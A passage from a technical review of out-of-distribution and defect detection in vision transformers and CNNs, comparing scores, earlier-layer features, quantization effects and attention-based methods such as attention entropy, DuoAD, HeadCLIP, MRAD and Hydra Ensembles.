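### No score is best for every network

Krumpl and colleagues found that, across their 56 ResNets, the choice of score alone explained 7% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of network alone explained 10%. The particular combination of network and score explained another 21%, so a score's average result does not reliably predict how it will perform on a particular network.

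The training recipe can have a large effect on ReAct, which caps very large activations and works when familiar and unfamiliar images differ in those activations. On the original ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 76.2%, ReAct wrongly accepted 16.8% of iNaturalist images. A more modern recipe raised the accuracy to 80.9%, but ReAct then wrongly accepted 88.6% of the images because the recipe had changed the activations it relied on. Scores based on distances or on broader statistics of the features were less affected, and the four ViTs showed the same difference between the kinds of score.

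Attention scores seem likely to be fragile in a similar way, because head entropy and artefact tokens also vary between models. A convincing test would cover several ViTs, including some trained with other recipes.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared about 20 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny-ImageNet. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT. For each setting, they ranked the scores and identified the group statistically indistinguishable from the best.

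On the ViT, two scores, GradNorm and the reconstruction error from kernel PCA, stayed competitive for near, intermediate and far OOD datasets. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient calculated from the network's output. Kernel PCA learns the main curved patterns of variation in the training vectors, and its reconstruction error measures how much of a new vector these patterns fail to reproduce. This method resembles the heatmap autoencoder but reconstructs features instead of maps.

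Scores that compare an image with a typical vector for each class did well on the convolutional network, especially with many classes, but less well on the ViT. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to how tightly the vectors of each class clustered around their mean. The clusters were tight in the convolutional network but looser in the ViT, perhaps because the ViT's features retained much of what the network had learned in pre-training.

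Their ranking is not directly comparable with the AUROCs above. It uses a measure that also takes the classifier's mistakes into account and evaluates OOD detection without the ID images that the classifier got wrong. Leaving these images out favours scores based on the classifier's output. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the softmax score separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC was only 67.7% for misclassified ID images. For nearest neighbours, the AUROCs were 89.1% and 84.0%.

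None of the scores in this large comparison uses an attention map. No published test seems to compare a map score with a Mahalanobis distance from the same ViT on unfamiliar photographs. In a related comparison on language models, the research group EleutherAI found that anomaly detectors based on attributions, which estimate how much each part of a network contributed to the output, did not consistently beat detectors based on the network's activations.

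### Features from earlier layers

If a ViT's last layer discards useful information, a detector could use the features of earlier layers instead of the attention maps to recover it. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven kinds of network, with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. They applied each network's final classification step to the features of every layer and used the highest probability as a measure of familiarity.

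A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the probabilities from several layers helped some networks, particularly CLIP, but made little difference for ViTs trained with class labels. In those networks, the early layers gave almost the same probability to every class.

This may be due more to the test than to the layers. The classification head of a supervised ViT was trained only on the last layer's features, so it may be unable to use earlier ones even if they contain useful information. Computing a separate Mahalanobis distance for each layer would avoid the problem.

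For CLIP, Meza De la Jara and colleagues developed a way to choose the layers without OOD images. CLIP, which has no fixed classification head, compares an image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The highest softmax probability over the phrases shows how familiar the image is. For each possible set of layers, they averaged this probability across its layers for each unlabelled ID image and calculated the entropy of a histogram of the averages. They then chose the set with the lowest entropy, whose averages were the most concentrated.

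| CLIP model and OOD data | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of 32 by 32 pixels, average of four datasets | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, average of four datasets | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, SUN | 37.4% | 45.6% |

The gains are large on average, but the result for SUN worsened. Low entropy is an imperfect guide because it measures only whether ID images receive similar scores. A layer that gave every image the same score, ID or OOD, would have zero entropy but be useless for detection. Always including the last layer reduces this risk but does not remove it.

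The improvement with CLIP shows that earlier layers can contain information that the last layer lacks. An attention map from an earlier layer might contain some of this information too. A fair test would compare that map with features from the same layer, because an improvement over the last layer's features could come from using an earlier layer rather than from using attention.

### Detection at low precision

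A detector may also behave differently on the device where it is deployed, because engineers often quantize a network, storing its weights and activations with fewer bits to save memory and time. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, measured how quantization affects the softmax score in small ViTs with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset.

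The classifiers were almost as accurate at 8 bits as at the usual 32, but both accuracy and detection got worse at 4 bits. The table gives the fall in AUPR averaged over five OOD datasets, with OOD images as the positive class. ImageNet-22k is another name for the full ImageNet collection.

| Model | Fall with ImageNet-22k pre-training, in points | Fall with ImageNet-1k only, in points |
|---|---|---|
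| ViT | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| DeiT III | 19.2 | 12.0 |

The networks with more pre-training lost more at 4 bits. The pre-trained ViT's lead over its counterpart fell from 7.6 points at full precision to 2.1 at 4 bits. The pre-trained DeiT III trailed its counterpart by 3.3 points at full precision and by 10.5 at 4 bits. Kuang and Wong suggest that strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) may protect detection better than a larger dataset. They did not test the Mahalanobis distance or other feature scores, which rounding errors could affect differently.

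They also drew attention rollout maps at each precision for one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph. The maps of the pre-trained DeiT III looked stable at 4 bits, even though that model's detection had worsened the most. In the DeiT III trained only on ImageNet-1k, bright artefacts moved to other parts of the picture, but detection worsened less. The maps were therefore a poor guide to how well the softmax score still worked.

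Kuang and Wong observe that the maps did not seem to change much for the unfamiliar photograph either. Two photographs are too few to show whether this holds generally, and the way they drew the maps could hide a difference. They discarded the lowest 90% of the values and took the maximum over the heads, which keeps the strongest peaks but removes most signs of attention spread thinly across the image.

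## Using attention to guide another detector

An attention map can guide a detector without supplying the OOD score itself. The map can select parts of the image or set how much weight each part gets, while the detector uses the features to determine whether the content is unfamiliar.

Much of the research on this approach concerns defect detection, which differs from OOD detection. A defect detector looks for flaws in a familiar product, such as a scratch or a bent thread on a screw, whereas an OOD detector has to flag objects that aren't screws. A method that finds scratches may therefore miss an unfamiliar object in perfect condition.

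### Outlining unknown objects on the road

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. One trained on street scenes has classes such as road, car and person, but none for a crate that has fallen off a lorry. In *AttEntropy*, Lis, Rottmann and colleagues (2022) looked for such objects in the attention weights of two public segmentation transformers, SETR and Segformer. Both had learned only the classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and received no further training.

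The method uses the attention between patches instead of the class token's row. In SETR, which works on a grid of 48 by 48 patches, it has four steps:

1. Average the attention heads in each layer and drop the class token.
2. For each patch, compute the entropy of its attention to all the patches, without dividing by log n.
3. Average these entropies over several layers.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and mark every pixel whose entropy is below a threshold.

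Suppose that each patch on the crate spreads its attention evenly over the crate's 20 patches, and each patch of road spreads its attention evenly over 800 patches of road. The attention entropy is then log 20, or about 3.0, for the crate patches and log 800, or about 6.7, for the road patches. Any threshold between these two values separates the crate's patches from the road's.

The entropy separated objects from the road best in roughly the first half of SETR's layers, where attention between patches depends mainly on how close they are and how similar they look. Individual layers also contained isolated low-entropy patches that matched no visible object, and averaging over layers suppressed many of them. Lis and colleagues chose the layers for their main results by looking at example maps.

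The method has no step that separates known objects from unknown ones. The researchers observed that attention concentrates within small and medium-sized objects whether or not their class was in the training data, so the method would mark a parked car as well as a crate. The distinction comes from the benchmarks, which score only the road area, and the Lost and Found test also leaves out objects from the Cityscapes classes.

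The table gives the AUPR with obstacle pixels as the target, and the share of road pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold that detects 95% of obstacle pixels. ODIN is the refined softmax score of Liang and colleagues. NFlowJS is a detector trained with artificial anomalies.

| Method | AUPR, Road Obstacles | Road flagged, Road Obstacles | AUPR, Lost and Found | Road flagged, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
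| Softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.9% | 13.1% | 55.0% | 12.9% |
| ODIN | 22.1% | 15.3% | 52.9% | 30.0% |
| Attention entropy, Segformer | 45.5% | 8.1% | 56.4% | 6.7% |
| Attention entropy, SETR | 72.9% | 2.5% | 73.0% | 2.9% |
| NFlowJS | 85.5% | 0.4% | 89.3% | 0.7% |

SETR's attention entropy clearly beat the other scores that need no anomaly training. The choice of layers explains only part of this lead, since averaging all of SETR's layers still gave AUPRs of 67.0% and 62.2%. But the results for the other scores appear to be taken from the benchmark's publication, not computed with the same SETR network, so some of the lead could come from the network.

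The lead is also less consistent when the benchmark counts whole objects. On Road Obstacles, SETR's average F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, was 41.6%, against 9.4% for ODIN. On Lost and Found, the scores were 38.0% and 34.5%. A known weakness is that attention concentrates at the horizon, where the road narrows, even when there is no obstacle, so small, distant objects are hard to pick out.

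The same two networks also separated obstacles, including other boats and land, from water and sky in photographs taken from a small boat. SETR's entropy reached an AUPR of 63.9%, compared with 18.6% for softmax and 5.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The entropy likely did better because it doesn't measure unfamiliarity. Open water is unfamiliar to a network trained on streets, so a score that measures unfamiliarity may flag the water as readily as a boat.

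### Locating an object and recognising it as unknown

These results support the argument that attention follows any salient object. If so, the map helps locate an unknown object but is of little use for detecting that it is unknown.

Lis and colleagues did not compare the entropies of known and unknown objects of the same size, so a smaller difference between them could remain. They studied patch rows in segmentation networks, and the class token's row in a classifier may behave differently.

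A detector could use the entropy to find objects and a feature distance to judge whether they are unfamiliar. The table illustrates this with invented figures. The detector treats an entropy below 5 as a sign of an object and a distance above 3 as a sign that the object is unfamiliar.

| Region | Entropy | Feature distance | Flagged by entropy | Flagged by distance | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
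| Parked car | 3.0 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Crate | 3.0 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road with a strange shadow | 6.7 | 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary road | 6.7 | 1 | No | No | No |

Only the combination flags the crate and nothing else. It would still miss an unknown object so large that its patches spread their attention widely, such as an overturned trailer that fills the road. The study did not test this combination.

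### Weighting patch distances by attention

DuoAD, a defect detector, combines attention with feature distances in a softer way, by multiplying them. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DuoAD*, start with one or a few photographs of a flawless product and store the feature vectors of their patches. For each patch of a new photograph, the detector then measures the distance from its vector fᵢ to the nearest stored vector m:

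sᵢ = min (1 − fᵢ · m),

where all the vectors have length 1. This is a nearest-neighbour distance, applied to patches instead of whole images.

The weights come from the class token's attention scores in the last layer, before the softmax. DuoAD rescales each head's scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages the heads, which gives a value āᵢ for each patch. The weight is

wᵢ = āᵢ − μ + 1,

where μ is the average of ā over the picture. The weights therefore average 1, and a patch with more attention than average gets a weight above 1. The final patch score is wᵢsᵢ, and the score for the whole picture is the mean of the highest 1% of values in the resulting map.

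Here is an example with one head and four patches. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.375.

| Patch | Attention score | Weight | Distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch on the product | 5 | 1.625 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Undamaged part of the product | 3 | 1.125 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Dust on the background | 1 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Clean background | 1 | 0.625 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

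The dust has the largest distance before weighting, but the scratch has the largest by a wide margin afterward. This depends on the scratch attracting attention. If its attention score were 1, like the background's, the scratch and the dust would both get a weight of 0.75, and the dust would still have the largest distance.

On pictures of objects from MVTec-AD, a standard set of product photographs, Tang and colleagues found that these networks gave damaged patches higher attention scores than undamaged parts of the product. The difference was clearest for defects covering at most 1% of the picture. This may be because a scratch stands out from the surface around it, rather than because attention detects the unfamiliar. A whole animal of a new class need not stand out any more than a familiar one does.

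The table shows what the weights add when DuoAD has one reference photograph and uses only the last layer's features. AUROC measures how well the detector separates defective from flawless products. PRO measures how well the map covers each defective region. VisA is a second set of product photographs.

| Network and dataset | AUROC without weights | AUROC with weights | PRO without weights | PRO with weights |
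|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, MVTec-AD | 94.3% | 95.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| DINOv2, VisA | 83.0% | 87.7% | 80.5% | 87.8% |
| DINOv3, MVTec-AD | 92.1% | 92.8% | 85.5% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3, VisA | 81.9% | 83.4% | 72.9% | 82.0% |
| MetaCLIP 2, MVTec-AD | 87.3% | 89.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2, VisA | 78.2% | 80.7% | 71.4% | 80.4% |

The weights helped in every case, and they helped more with locating defects than with detecting them. But in all six cases, averaging the distances from three layers, without attention weights, gave a higher AUROC than using the weights. The complete DuoAD uses both, along with rotated and mirrored copies of the reference photographs. With DINOv3, it reached AUROCs of 97.7% and 93.2%. The ablation has no version of the complete system without the weights, so their contribution to these figures is unclear.

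DuoAD works almost as well with attention weights from after the softmax as with scores from before it. The softmax discards only the overall level of each head's scores, which DuoAD's rescaling would remove anyway. The two versions therefore differ only in how sharply they favour the highest-scoring patches. With weights from after the softmax, the complete system's AUROC on VisA fell from 93.2% to 92.7%. It fell to 80.3% when the researchers also scaled the weights by their maximum instead of centring them on 1, because a few patches then dominate and the distances of all the others shrink towards zero.

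### Learning which heads to use

*Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2025) introduces HeadCLIP, another defect detector, which weights attention heads instead of patches. HeadCLIP is built on CLIP and compares each patch's vector with text vectors for a normal and a damaged object, so it needs no training photographs of the product it inspects. It learns one weight for each head in several layers from photographs of other products with the defects marked.

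The model multiplies each head's output zₕ by a weight wₕ before passing it on, which leaves the head's attention map in that layer unchanged. Suppose a scratch changes a texture head's output by 0.4, while another head's output varies by 0.5 from one product to the next. If both heads have equal weights, this variation can hide the scratch. Giving the texture head a weight of 1.5 and the other head a weight of 0.5 turns these changes into 0.6 and 0.25, which makes the scratch easier to detect.

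The table compares HeadCLIP's average results with and without the learned weights over seven sets of product photographs and, separately, over sets of medical images. Both versions leave out a later step that combines the scores for patches and whole images.

| Measure | Products, without | Products, with | Medical, without | Medical, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, pixels | 94.2% | 95.0% | 83.8% | 84.9% |
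| AUPR, pixels | 40.1% | 44.5% | 46.2% | 47.2% |
| PRO | 83.8% | 84.6% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| AUROC, whole images | 88.4% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 90.7% |

The gains are mostly small. Whole-image detection hardly changes, partly because the whole-image score in this test does not use the reweighted heads directly. The largest gain, in pixel AUPR on product photographs, varies a lot between datasets. AUPR rose by 11.9 points on SDD, a set with surface cracks, but fell by 2.3 points on BTAD.

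Jeong and colleagues also matched the heads with words. Heads with weights above 1 tended to match words for colour, texture and spatial layout, and many of the others matched place names, websites or brands. This weighting makes sense for finding scratches, but OOD detection may depend more on heads that identify objects, so the weights probably wouldn't transfer to it.

### Replacing queries and keys with values

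Standard attention can be a poor guide to small flaws. Xu, Lv and colleagues (2026) write in *MRAD* that CLIP's attention often focuses on a few dominant tokens, which helps the model recognise the whole object but can suppress local detail. Their detector, MRAD, therefore changes how patches exchange information, as do HeadCLIP and an earlier CLIP-based detector, AnomalyCLIP.

The change is to compute the attention weights from the values alone:

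softmax(VVᵀ/√d)V.

Each patch now gathers information from patches with similar values, usually including itself. Suppose two patches of metal have the value (2, 0) and a scratch has the value (0, 2). If standard attention gives the first metal patch 80% of the weight in every row and the others 10% each, all three outputs are (1.8, 0.2), and the scratch can't be told apart from the metal. With value-value attention, the scratch's scores are 0, 0 and 4/√2, or about 2.8, so 89% of its weight falls on itself and its output is about (0.2, 1.8). The metal patches' outputs are about (1.9, 0.1), so the scratch remains distinct. A patch with a very long value vector could still dominate, because long vectors produce large dot products.

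Neither the MRAD nor the HeadCLIP study reports results for the same detector with standard attention, so it is unclear how much this change improves detection. Both versions of HeadCLIP, with and without head weights, use value-value attention.

Comparisons between whole methods don't isolate the effect of value-value attention. MRAD stores features of normal and defective regions from one set of products and checks which of them a new patch resembles. Without any training, it reached an average pixel AUROC of 85.5% over 13 datasets, compared with 73.0% for WinCLIP, which leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged. But MRAD used labelled examples of defects, which WinCLIP didn't have. The untrained MRAD was much worse than WinCLIP at deciding whether an MVTec-AD image contained a defect, with an AUROC of 79.0% against 91.8%. AnomalyCLIP and the best trained version of MRAD reached average pixel AUROCs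 of 91.0% and 92.7%, but both use value-value attention, so the difference between them can't measure its effect.

DuoAD's finding that small defects attract attention may be compatible with the concern about dominant tokens, because the networks differ. DuoAD's measurements come mainly from DINOv2 with registers, while MRAD uses CLIP. When Tang and colleagues tried MetaCLIP 2, which is related to CLIP, attention concentrated on a few background patches, which fits the concern about CLIP. DuoAD also uses attention only as a moderate weight and leaves the features unchanged.

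The case for value-value attention is weaker in OOD detection, because recognising a new object usually requires information from the whole object, not just from similar patches. Xu and colleagues themselves keep standard attention for the class token, which contributes to the score for the whole image.

### Ensembles of different attention heads

Hydra Ensembles apply head selection directly to OOD detection. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which tends to make its confidence more reliable, but three separate networks take about three times as long to run. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) makes the three members from one ViT-Base by removing different heads from each copy. The method trains the copies a little further, then merges them into one network that keeps their heads separate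 and averages the weights of the small networks between the attention steps. At low numerical precision, the merged network took 1.07 times as long to run as a single ViT.

The researchers chose which heads to remove in two ways. The first removes the heads whose absence should increase classification error the least. The second uses extra validation data to find the heads that matter most for judging uncertainty. The table gives averages over several OOD datasets. "Pruned" means a single network with some heads removed.

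| Model | AUROC, ImageNet-1k | FPR95, ImageNet-1k | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT | 84.4% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 40.3% |
| Three separate ViTs | 85.5% | 46.9% | 86.1% | 38.7% |
| Pruned, by classification error | 84.4% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Pruned, with uncertainty data | 85.7% | 50.2% | 89.8% | 37.8% |
| Hydra, by classification error | 85.4% | 50.5% | 88.9% | 39.6% |
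| Hydra, with uncertainty data | 86.3% | 47.6% | 89.4% | 36.4% |

Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from choosing the heads, not from combining three networks. On CIFAR-100, the best single pruned network had a slightly higher AUROC than the ensemble, although the ensemble had a lower FPR95. This pruned network's heads were chosen partly by their effect on OOD detection. If the images used for that choice resembled the test images, the gain may be smaller on other kinds of OOD data.

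In a test with CLIP, Gabetni and colleagues removed about two of the 12 heads per layer from both the image and the text encoder. They did not retrain the networks, so the results show the effect of removing heads separately from that of further training. With ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, the AUROC rose from 70.8% for the full network to 76.9% for a single pruned network chosen with uncertainty data, and the ensemble reached 76.8%. Removing heads by classification error alone lowered the AUROC to 67.4%. Some heads therefore seem to make unfamiliar images harder to detect, but classification error alone was not enough to find them.
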